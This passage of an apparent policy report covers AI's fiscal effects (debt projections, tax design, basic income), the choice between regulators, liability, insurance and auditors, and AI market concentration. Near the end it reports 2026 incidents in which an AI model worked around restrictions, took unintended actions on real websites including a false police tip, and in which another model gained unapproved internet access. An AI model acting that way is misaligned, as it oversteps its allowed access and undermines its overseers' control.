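| Job losses | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, labor force participation down 1 point | Richest fifth, through wages and capital | About 49% of GDP lower |
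| Capital takes all | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 points | Richest fifth, through capital only | 49% of GDP lower |

Unequal gains reduce debt more than shared gains because the richest fifth of households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households. The result for job losses is probably too favorable because it assumes that the remaining workers make up the lost output and leaves out the extra benefits that unemployed people would claim.

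Dynan and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios, which are mild for transformative AI. In the first three, GDP after 30 years is 16% higher than it would otherwise have been, and in the scenario where capital takes all, it is 35% higher. The results are therefore a better guide to how the budget responds to growth than to how large the response would be.

### Why federal spending would fall behind

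In the shared-gains scenario, 30 of the 39 points of debt reduction come from non-interest spending growing more slowly than GDP. Higher revenue relative to GDP contributes only 2 points. The other 7 are a net effect, because existing debt shrinks relative to a larger economy but the higher interest rates that the CBO expects faster growth to bring offset part of that reduction. If interest rates stayed the same, debt would be another 12 points lower.

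Revenue contributes little because it rises roughly in line with the economy. Tax brackets rise no faster than inflation, so incomes that outpace inflation push people into higher brackets, but after three decades this adds only 0.14% of GDP to revenue.

Social Security, the public pension program, shows how spending can fall behind wages. A new retiree's pension depends on past wages, but later increases only match inflation. Suppose someone earning $60,000 retires on $24,000 a year, or 40% of their pay. If wages grow 1% a year faster than prices, after 20 years the same job pays about $73,000 in today's money, and the pension is worth 33% of that. If wages grow 5% a year faster than prices, the job pays $159,000 and the pension is worth only 15% of it.

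Growth also lifts some people above the income limit for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year, pays for things such as defense, research and transportation. Dynan and colleagues assume it rises only with inflation for ten years, then gradually shifts to growing at the same rate as GDP. In their projection, it falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056, although part of that decline would happen without AI.

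Thirty points of debt over 30 years is roughly one percentage point of GDP a year in lower spending, with less early on and more later. That is a modest change for a country whose governments together spent 37.7% of GDP in 2025. The estimate covers only the federal government. States and cities have to keep their operating budgets close to balance, so they would probably spend their extra revenue or cut taxes.

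### Why Congress might change the law

Dynan and colleagues caution that the projected savings "may prove at least partly illusory" because Congress has generally acted to keep revenue and several kinds of spending in step with the economy. Relative to GDP, federal revenue, nondefense discretionary spending, and spending on benefits outside Social Security and the major health programs have shown no trend in six decades. Defense spending has shown none in three decades.

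This record fits an income elasticity of public spending close to 1, meaning that spending grows about as fast as income. Pensioners may judge their pensions by what workers around them earn, and a school system that can't match private salaries will lose teachers. If Congress responded to both pressures, government would keep roughly its current share of a larger economy.

Social Security is different because its formula works automatically, so pensions would fall behind wages unless Congress voted to prevent this. Large deficits also give Congress a reason to accept the savings. The CBO expects federal spending to average 23.8% of GDP from 2027 to 2036 and revenue to average 17.7%, according to American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

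### Growth that goes to capital

In the scenario where all the gains go to capital, productivity growth speeds up by twice as much as in the unequal-gains scenario, but debt falls by the same 49 points because the government collects less tax on each extra dollar. Dynan and colleagues assume a 15% tax rate on the new capital income, well below the 25.9% that the richest fifth pay on average.

The economists base their 15% tax rate on the average of two rates. New investments that earn just enough to cover the cost of funding them are taxed at about 10%, while existing assets and unusually profitable investments are taxed at about 28%. The 28% combines the 21% corporate tax with an effective rate of about 9% on what shareholders receive. The shareholder rate is low because shareholders can delay selling their shares and their heirs can avoid tax on past gains. The average is 19%, which the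 economists lower to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

If the richest fifth received the same gains through both wages and capital, debt would be 94 percentage points lower than the CBO projects, at about 81% of GDP, which is below today's level. The 45-point difference comes entirely from the assumed tax rate, which is a rough estimate. The difference is mostly in borrowing, because taxing capital lightly doesn't by itself make the government spend less.

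### Displaced workers, longer lives and defense

A larger boom would help the budget more but could create new costs. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit by about five points of GDP by 2036. They find that five side effects of AI could cancel more than half of that improvement. One is a shift of income toward lightly taxed capital. The other four would raise spending: longer lives, fewer people working, higher interest rates and an arms race.

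Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, reports economists' estimates that a highly disruptive scenario would add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036 and leave 6 million fewer people working. AI could also add around $60 billion to interest costs and more than $350 billion to defense spending over a decade. The defense figure averages only about a tenth of a percent of GDP a year, so most of the lost deficit improvement must come from jobs, taxes and longer lives.

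AI's effects on health care could either increase or reduce the deficit. AI might make treatment cheaper, but it might also find more conditions to treat and help people live longer, so that they collect benefits for more years. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025) simulates these effects on programs for older Americans. Depending on what kind of change AI brings, the annual deficit in 2044 could be 1.63% of GDP higher or 0.82% lower. If the deficit grew because people lived longer, most of them would probably think the money was well spent.

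Supporting displaced workers could cost relatively little if the government paid only them. In the "capital takes all" scenario, about 6% fewer people work, or roughly 10 million out of a labor force of 170 million. Paying each of them $40,000 a year would cost $400 billion, about 1.3% of today's GDP.

Existing programs would pay them much less. Unemployment insurance usually replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Someone whose whole occupation is disappearing may need longer than that to retrain. Dynan and colleagues suggest wage insurance as one alternative. Under an earlier program, workers aged 50 or older who had lost their jobs to foreign trade received half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Officials running a similar program for AI would have trouble telling who had lost a job because of AI, so Congress might have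 to cover other laid-off workers too, which would cost more.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier technological changes, and therefore advises against redesigning taxes in advance (ITIF 2026). However, Dynan and colleagues cite research on places that lost jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s. Employment there generally recovered fully, but almost entirely because new people entered the local workforce. Tax revenue could recover in the same way while the people who lost their jobs still needed help.

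Congress could approve aid in advance, to start automatically if unemployment stayed above a set level. In July 2026 Elmendorf told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

### The Baumol effect

The Baumol effect is the rise in the relative cost of services whose productivity grows slowly. A teacher may teach the same number of children as 50 years ago, but as other jobs become more productive and better paid, schools have to raise pay to keep their teachers.

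Suppose a country has 100 workers, each earning $50,000. Eighty make goods, and 20 work for the government as teachers and nurses. GDP is $5 million, and public services cost $1 million. AI then doubles what each goods worker can make, and wages double everywhere. GDP rises to $10 million, measured in goods.

| Case | Public workers | Cost of public services | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | $1 million | 20% |
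| Same services as before | 20 | $2 million | 20% |
| Services grow as fast as goods | 33 | $3.3 million | 33% |
| Same services, but AI also doubles public workers' productivity | 10 | $1 million | 10% |

Keeping the same services takes the same share of GDP as before. If voters want education and health care to improve as fast as everything else they consume, the share rises to a third. A budget that rose only with the price of goods would stay at $1 million and pay for 10 teachers and nurses, half as many as before. That loss of staff is one reason to doubt that Congress would let discretionary spending rise only with inflation.

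AI could reverse the effect by automating public services. In the last row, AI helps both sectors equally, and the same services take half the share of GDP. AI might help public services more, since tutoring, diagnosis and casework involve a lot of reading, writing and judgment. But much of nursing is physical, and parents may want a human teacher even if software explains the material better.

The Baumol effect also requires wages to rise. If all the gains from AI go to owners of capital, people who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI. The government could keep employing the same teachers at the same pay while GDP grew, and spending on their pay would fall as a share of GDP. Rising wages push up the cost of public services, while stagnant wages and lost jobs push up demand for transfers, so the two pressures are unlikely to be strongest in the same economy.

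### What a basic income would add

A universal basic income gives everyone a regular payment whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues consider $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for one person, and put the cost at more than $5 trillion. The table assumes a population of 340 million and a current GDP of about $32 trillion.

| Payment per person per year | Total cost | Share of today's GDP | Share if GDP doubles |
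|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $5.1 trillion | 16% | 8% |
| $30,000 | $10.2 trillion | 32% | 16% |

Adding the $15,000 payment to current American government spending would bring the total to about 54% of GDP, a little below France's 57.5%. If GDP doubled and other spending stayed at the same share of GDP, the total would be about 46%.

Growth makes a basic income more affordable only if the payment grows more slowly than the economy. In a country twice as rich, people might consider $15,000 very little. If Congress raised the payment in line with GDP, the basic income would cost 16% of GDP however rich the country became.

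Congress could cut the cost by about a fifth if it paid only adults, or by more if it abolished existing benefits. But existing benefits go mainly to people who are old, disabled, poor or raising children, and dividing the same money equally would leave many of them worse off.

The spending share would also overstate how much a basic income changed people's lives. Someone who received $15,000 and paid $15,000 more in tax would be no better or worse off, but public spending would rise by $15,000.

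Voters might prefer government jobs to cash payments. Dynan and colleagues describe a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine AI and robots doing almost all paid work. Thirty-nine percent wanted a guaranteed public job for anyone who asked, and 31% wanted a monthly payment for every adult. Jobs caring for old people or children would add to government purchases, while monthly payments would add to transfers.

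### How much a tax on work can raise

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that taxes on labor could raise as the labor share, the part of national income that workers receive, declines. In their model the maximum, as a share of output, is

*s* / (1 + *e* × *s*)

Here *s* is the labor share and *e* measures how much less people work when taxes reduce the reward for working. The table uses an *e* of 0.5, which means that a 10% cut in the fraction of pay that workers keep reduces work by about 5%.

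| Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

American governments collect about 25% of GDP in taxes. If the labor share fell to 20%, even a 91% tax on work, which few voters would accept, could not raise that much.

Wages don't have to fall when the labor share does. If output tripled while the labor share fell from 60% to 20%, workers would earn the same total as before, and the same tax rate on wages would raise the same number of dollars. But that revenue would be only a third as large relative to GDP.

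This distinction explains much of the disagreement with ITIF, which calculates that the labor share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year to reduce tax revenue. Even then, growth would restore the lost revenue the following year. The calculation is evidence against a sudden collapse in revenue, but government could still shrink relative to the economy while revenue kept rising in dollars.

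The near-term estimates are also modest. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid growth from AI would add up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030. That is about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit the CBO expects that year, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). The Trump administration is more optimistic. It assumes 3% annual growth and projects that this, along with tariffs and lower interest rates, will halve the deficit over ten years, according to Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026).

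Axios attributes the small gain to low taxes on capital. The top federal rate is 37% on wages, compared with 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. But a shareholder can face both capital taxes on the same profits, which together take about 40%. The Cato Institute disputes that the tax code favors capital at all. The top rates, considered alone, give that view some support, but much capital income avoids one of the two taxes because it belongs to retirement accounts or endowments, or because the owner never sells the asset.

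### Taxing consumption or the use of AI

Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes as labor's share of income falls. People who live off their investments pay these taxes when they spend the money.

A sales tax is less of a deterrent to saving than a tax on investment income. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 10% by waiting a year. With a 25% sales tax, they can buy $80 of goods now or $88 of goods next year, so waiting still earns them 10%. A 50% tax on investment income would cut their return to 5%.

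Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%, compared with 25% for Denmark's value-added tax, which is among the highest in the world. A flat consumption tax also takes a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they earn, but the government could offset this by giving everyone an equal payment.

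The larger weakness of a consumption tax is that the owners of AI companies might reinvest nearly everything they earn. American consumption is about two thirds of GDP. If it fell to one third, the tax would need a rate of 75% to raise the same revenue.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI use only when people buy it for themselves. They would tax a household's chatbot subscription but not a hospital's, because taxes on business equipment and supplies push firms toward less efficient production methods. They similarly see taxes on computing power or robots as taxes on investment, which should mostly wait until labor and consumption taxes no longer work.

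Exempting business use of AI from tax would benefit AI developers. Korinek discloses in *Public finance in the age of AI* that he holds an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis. The principle of exempting business use comes from a well-known 1971 result in tax theory.

Taxes on AI alone could not pay for a much larger government today. Michel notes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that even a 100% tax on a projected $1.4 trillion of AI spending would raise less than the federal deficit. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* also finds narrow AI taxes inadequate and argues for taxing capital income more effectively. Neither objection would hold if AI produced most of the country's income, but a tax on AI would then be close to a general tax on capital.

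### Trammell and Patel's capital tax

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that if robots could replace workers, a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In their account, capital and labor have historically needed each other. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated more capital, each unit earned less and wages rose. If robots could use the hammers, more capital would no longer have these effects, and nearly all income would eventually go to whoever owned the most capital and saved the most.

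They prefer it to a consumption tax partly because it would spread ownership, and political power along with it. Rich people might also put off spending until a government cut the consumption tax.

The tax on capital would have to be global because investors can build their next factory elsewhere. Suppose two countries start with equal capital and one raises its tax, so that investors put all new money into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country takes around a decade to have twice as much capital as the other. If robots raise that return to 100%, it takes less than a year. Governments could tax land, which cannot move, but Trammell and Patel put natural resources at no more than 5% of world income, too little for a tax on them to limit inequality.

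Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a capital tax could hurt workers even if every country adopted it. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. With a 50% tax on capital income, they would fund only projects that earn at least 8% before tax, so a machine that would have earned 6% never gets built. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less. Albrecht also thinks the labor share might settle at 30% or 40% rather than approach zero, because computers become obsolete quickly and investors have to keep replacing them.

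Albrecht's argument is persuasive for a long transition in which most people still live on wages. It weakens as wages become a smaller part of income, because the government could pay workers more from the tax than they lost in wages. The argument also assumes that savers would need the whole return to keep investing. Some profits come from monopoly or from owning something nobody can reproduce, and if the government could identify these profits, it could tax them heavily without discouraging investment.

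Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more extreme economy in which AI systems own all the capital and use most output for their own purposes. Taxes on wages and consumption would then raise almost nothing, so people would live on revenue from a tax on the AI systems' capital. A higher tax now would leave less capital to grow and be taxed later. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate is about 4% a year, which reflects how much people prefer income now to income later.

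If AI's capital earned 20% a year, that tax would raise about a quarter of annual output. Government spending would be a smaller share of GDP than in the United States today, even though people would depend on the government for everything they bought.

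## Whether AI's harms need regulators or can be left to courts, insurers and private auditors

Both sides accept that AI can hurt people who never agreed to the risk, but they disagree about who can prevent this at the lowest cost. Supporters of regulation want officials to require precautions in advance. Opponents would let developers choose the precautions but make them pay for any harm afterward, with insurers and private auditors checking on them in the meantime.

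### Why American regulators took over from courts

Until the late nineteenth century, American courts handled most disputes over train crashes, unsafe food and workplace injuries. Between 1887 and 1917, regulatory agencies took over much of this work. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2003) argues that this happened because firms had grown large enough to subvert the courts.

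A court makes a firm pay after an accident, whereas a regulator can fine it for lacking a precaution even if nothing has gone wrong. Accidents are rare, so a court's penalty has to be very large to make precautions worth their cost. Inspectors find missing precautions more often than accidents happen, so a smaller fine is enough. But the larger the penalty, the more a firm will spend to escape it by bribing officials, threatening them or dragging out the case, all of which Glaeser and Shleifer call "subversion".

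Suppose better brakes cost a small railroad $1,000 a year and cut its yearly chance of a crash from 10% to 5%. A crash does $30,000 of damage, so the brakes are worth buying. An inspector would notice missing brakes half the time, so a $2,000 fine is enough to make the railroad buy them. Under a negligence rule, which makes only careless railroads pay, a court has to charge $10,000 because it acts only after a crash. Under strict liability, which makes railroads pay for every crash, it has to charge $20,000 because the railroad would pay for some crashes even with good brakes.

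Suppose that subverting a judge or an inspector costs $50,000, whatever the size of the railroad. A railroad will pay a penalty below that amount, but subvert the judge or inspector to avoid a larger one.

| Size of railroad | Inspector's fine | Negligence payment | Strict liability payment | What works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $2,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | Courts and inspectors |
| 10 times larger | $20,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | Inspectors only |
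| 100 times larger | $200,000 | $1 million | $2 million | Neither |

For small railroads, courts are the better choice. Strict liability lets each railroad decide whether to buy the brakes, while an inspector makes every railroad buy them, even if its routes are so flat that they make no difference. For medium-sized railroads, crude rules are better because they work where more precise ones fail. If the government can't make subversion harder or break up the largest railroads, it might as well leave them alone, since intervening would add corruption without preventing crashes. Glaeser and Shleifer think this explains why Progressive reformers wanted a professional civil service and smaller companies as well as new regulators.

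American firms grew much larger between 1832 and 1917. An incomplete survey in 1832 found 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000, and by 1917 there were 278 firms with more than $20 million. The courts also served victims badly. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing. In 1866, a New York court ruled that a railroad responsible for a fire owed damages only for the nearest house, partly on the grounds that no private fortune could cover all the losses from such a fire.

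But low payments do not prove that companies had subverted the courts, because many judges openly favored business and the law itself denied compensation to workers who had been careless. The timing also only loosely supports the idea that subversion led to regulation, which came years or even decades after firms had become too powerful for the courts. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that reform had to wait until enough voters had suffered from railroads, factories and corrupt city governments.

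Their more recent example is the stock markets of Poland and the Czech Republic in the 1990s. Poland set up an independent regulator with strict rules, and its market developed quickly. The Czechs relied on courts, which could not cope with widespread fraud, and their market collapsed. Two countries are a small sample, but they had similar incomes and had both recently left communism.

The article *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* replies that officials and judges are open to bias and subversion, so neither is better in general. Glaeser and Shleifer would agree about weak states. In 1992, Russia created an anti-monopoly commission that left the giant companies alone and drew up lists of small firms, such as bakeries, that might abuse their local market power. Some paid bribes to get off the lists.

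### Applying the model to AI developers

An AI disaster would be rare and enormously expensive, so a penalty large enough to deter one would also give a developer good reason to fight it. On Glaeser and Shleifer's reasoning, that favors setting rules in advance. But American judges are much harder to bribe now than in 1890, and juries have awarded damages so large that some companies have sought regulation as protection. A developer's main advantages in court today are lawful ones, such as better lawyers and the money to delay a case for years.

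Companies can also pressure the governments that write the rules. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado resembles the bottom row of the table if the original law was sound, but if it was badly designed, the lawsuits may have helped to remove a mistake.

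The model also fits AI less well because it assumes the regulator knows which precautions work. Nobody can tell whether an AI system will stay under human control as reliably as an inspector can tell whether a train has good brakes. The new AI laws therefore mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents.

The fines are also small. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would cap them at $1 million a day for a continuing violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That is $365 million a year, while the safeguards in the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster cost $2 billion a year, so a company that cared only about money would pay the fine. Fines of this size can make a company publish a document but not buy expensive protection. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a judge to order compliance. An order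 would be harder to ignore, but seeking one would bring the dispute back to the courts.

### Strict liability

An advantage of strict liability for AI is that it leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its models better than any official does. If the developer had to pay for all the harm its models caused, it would look for the cheapest way to prevent that harm. Victims would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. This could work well for harms that victims can trace to a particular model and that the developer can afford to pay for.

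Liability fails when a disaster costs more than the developer owns. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that this problem cannot explain why regulation replaced lawsuits in the Progressive Era, because firms were becoming more able to pay at the time. An AI developer could be rich enough to wear down its opponents in court and still be far too poor to pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Courts could try to solve this by charging developers extra for small accidents that might have been catastrophes. In the earlier example, a developer with $500 billion in assets could cause a $10 trillion disaster, leaving $9.5 trillion unpaid. If 1,000 small accidents happened for every such disaster, courts could add $9.5 billion to the bill for each one, and the developer would face the full cost on average. If only ten happened, courts would have to add $950 billion to each bill, more than the developer owns.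 The approach therefore depends on many small accidents happening before each disaster. The developer would also have a strong reason to fight a $9.5 billion penalty for an accident that did little damage.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages useful activity. They argue that firms meeting a safety standard should therefore sometimes face lower damages or none. A hospital might then be more willing to use a diagnostic model that saves lives on average but sometimes errs. But if the standard were too weak, it would not protect patients adequately, and those harmed could receive less compensation or none.

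### Compulsory insurance

A government could require AI developers to carry insurance, as most governments require drivers to. Insurers would have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more, and victims could collect from the insurer as well as the developer.

Car insurers can set sensible prices because they see millions of accidents. Insurers have no such record for AI disasters, and a single flaw in a popular model could produce claims from all its users at once. Insurers also have limited money. Nuclear power is the closest precedent. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. The Fukushima disaster in Japan cost more than $100 billion. American law limits what the industry owes, so after an accident on that scale, victims would depend on Congress for the rest.

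Insurance can give developers a reason to prevent ordinary harms, but the government remains the insurer of last resort for the largest ones, which widens its scope.

### Private auditors

Private auditors could check a developer's safety work without the government having to hire hundreds of AI experts. Illinois has chosen this approach, but developers there will hire and pay their own auditors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors to compete to be the most lenient as a result. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and many of the top-rated ones later failed.

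The Great American AI Act would try to prevent this by having a federal agency license the auditors. The agency would write rules on conflicts of interest and could revoke licenses. Large developers would have to show the auditors unredacted documents and be audited every six months. The agency could demand an extra audit after a serious incident.

This would give auditors something to lose if they approved unsafe work. Bullock notes, however, that the draft would penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but sets no clear consequence if the auditor finds the safeguards inadequate. He doubts that courts would let the agency fill this gap with its own rules.

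Private audits are thus only a partial alternative to regulation. Someone has to keep the auditors honest and act on what they find, and a public regulator is the obvious candidate. That regulator could be much smaller than one that did all the inspections itself.

### What governments have chosen

Most of the new rules require developers to disclose information. The table describes the requirements for the largest developers. The American laws and bills in it apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

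| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to New York's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
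| US executive order of June 2026 | Issued | None; developers may let the government test models before release |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents; have licensed auditors check compliance |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; not passed | Similar to the draft act |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents |
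| Britain | No general AI law | None; developers may let a public institute test models |

The three state laws deliberately impose light requirements. xAI complies with California's by publishing a framework that describes its safety work in general terms. Bullock calls the framework "barebones" and sees no realistic way for the state to demand more. The draft federal act would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for such frameworks.

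Under the June executive order, the National Security Agency leads voluntary tests of how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. On June 12, soon after the order, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5. Bullock argues that, whether or not the decision was justified, officials improvised with powers Congress had designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. A government without a regulator may still intervene, and its emergency powers are likely to be blunter than ordinary rules. Bullock wants Congress to start building expertise now because an agency cannot acquire it in a few months.

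Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act on June 4. In July they and other members introduced its rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. That would be a much larger power than requiring paperwork. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first.

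The European Union has gone further. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. From August 2026, the European Commission can enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, much closer to the cost of serious safeguards than the American fines are.

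Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, and indicated that the agreement should come before a British AI bill.

### What the regulators cost

The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would license the auditors and run the reporting system. The table compares that amount with the approximate budgets of other regulators and testing bodies.

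| Body | Yearly budget | Share of the country's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under the draft act | $100 million | 0.0003% |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million | 0.002% |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $1 billion | 0.003% |
| US Food and Drug Administration | $7 billion | 0.02% |

The federal center would cost each American about 30 cents a year. Even if it grew to the size of the Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medicines and most of the food supply, American government spending would rise only from 37.7% to about 37.72% of GDP. Industry fees cover much of the cost of both older American agencies, and an AI regulator could charge similar fees.

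AI regulation could therefore widen the scope of government considerably while leaving its size almost unchanged. The export-control order is an extreme case, since it took a leading AI model off the market at almost no cost to the Treasury.

Developers, not the Treasury, would pay for the audits, the staff who write the reports and any delays. If the rules kept a useful medical model off the market for six months, the patients who missed out would be harmed most, and that harm would not appear in anyone's accounts.

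### How well AI companies have policed themselves

Incidents in 2026 give some evidence on whether developers need outside supervision. Anthropic reported on October 9 that its model Claude, during tests and internal use, had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one version sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

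OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and says it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Both companies disclosed embarrassing failures and changed how they worked. OpenAI also gave up 11 days of work on its best models while competing closely with its rivals. These actions are evidence against the view that competition always makes developers ignore safety.

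But the companies set their own restrictions and decided for themselves whether their fixes were good enough. The false tip also went undetected and unreported for two months, a delay the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable". Existing law might not have helped much, because California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents starts only when a developer discovers one, and a false tip that injured nobody would probably not count.

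These cases are also a biased sample, because the public hears only from developers that look for problems and disclose them. A company that monitors its models carefully and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that does neither. A law requiring every developer to report similar incidents would remove this disadvantage and cost little, which is a good reason to adopt one even if developers usually behave well.

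The incidents provide much weaker evidence about expensive precautions. Neither company had to choose between preventing a disaster and keeping a large share of its profits, and the case for stronger regulation rests on that choice.

### Attempts to remove or delay the rules

Some politicians have been trying to reduce AI regulation while others add to it. In the United States, efforts to reduce it have mostly relied on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal rules implicitly override laws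 like Colorado's where the two conflict.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. Congress could, but *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) says that would take a bipartisan compromise. The politics are difficult for opponents of regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. States kept passing AI laws in 2026 despite the president's warning, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026).

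Congress has not passed much either. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Preemption could narrow or widen the overall scope of government, depending on what replaces the state laws. The 2025 ban would have replaced them with almost nothing. The Great American AI Act would create a federal regulator but block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock would support replacing the state safety laws with equivalent federal ones, but he opposes the draft as written because he thinks courts would read "specifically regulating" to cover more than those laws.

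The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower, covering only new state requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed changing it so that states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Federal rules would then add to the strictest state laws, though someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective. According to Broadband Breakfast, Democrats take control of the House in January, which may help Trahan's version.

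In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the new deadline would be August 2028. The Commission wanted to give companies more time because the technical standards they needed were not ready. The delay would postpone the growth in government's scope without canceling it, but it would also give companies longer to lobby for weaker rules.

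## Whether the AI industry is concentrated enough to need public control

Industrial monopolies gave governments a reason, separate from accidents, to control private business. In 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Act, which made it illegal to monopolize a trade, and in the following decades most states set up commissions to control what electricity and telephone companies could charge. If one or two companies came to dominate AI permanently, governments would have a similar reason to expand those powers.

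### One firm or five

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. This usually happens when it costs a lot to set up and very little to serve each extra customer, as with water supply. AI looks similar in some ways, because training a model is expensive and answering one question is cheap.

Suppose that training a good model costs $10 billion a year, that a billion people want to use one, and that answering each person's questions costs another $100 a year.

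| Firms sharing the market equally | Total training cost | Training cost per user | Total cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $10 | $110 |
| 2 | $20 billion | $20 | $120 |
| 5 | $50 billion | $50 | $150 |

Five firms spend $40 billion a year more than one firm would. But a monopolist would probably charge more than $110. If it charged $200 and five firms charged $150, competition would leave each user $50 better off. For society as a whole, that saving does not justify the duplicated training, because the money would otherwise have gone to the monopolist's shareholders. The duplication is justified only if competition also attracts more users or produces better models, and those benefits are worth more than $40 per user.

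Competition might not last, either. Once five firms have trained their models, each can gain customers by cutting its price, as long as the price stays above $100. If prices fall close to $100, no firm recovers its training costs, and firms may close or merge until only one remains. Utility regulation accepts the monopoly and holds its price near $110.

### How a leader could become entrenched

The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that much of the AI supply chain is already highly concentrated. They and other scholars also expect an early lead to grow. A leading company can raise money for training runs that its rivals cannot afford, offer the model cheaply or for free, and train the next model on what its many users type. The better model then attracts even more users. This is a network effect, in which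 a product becomes more valuable as more people use it.

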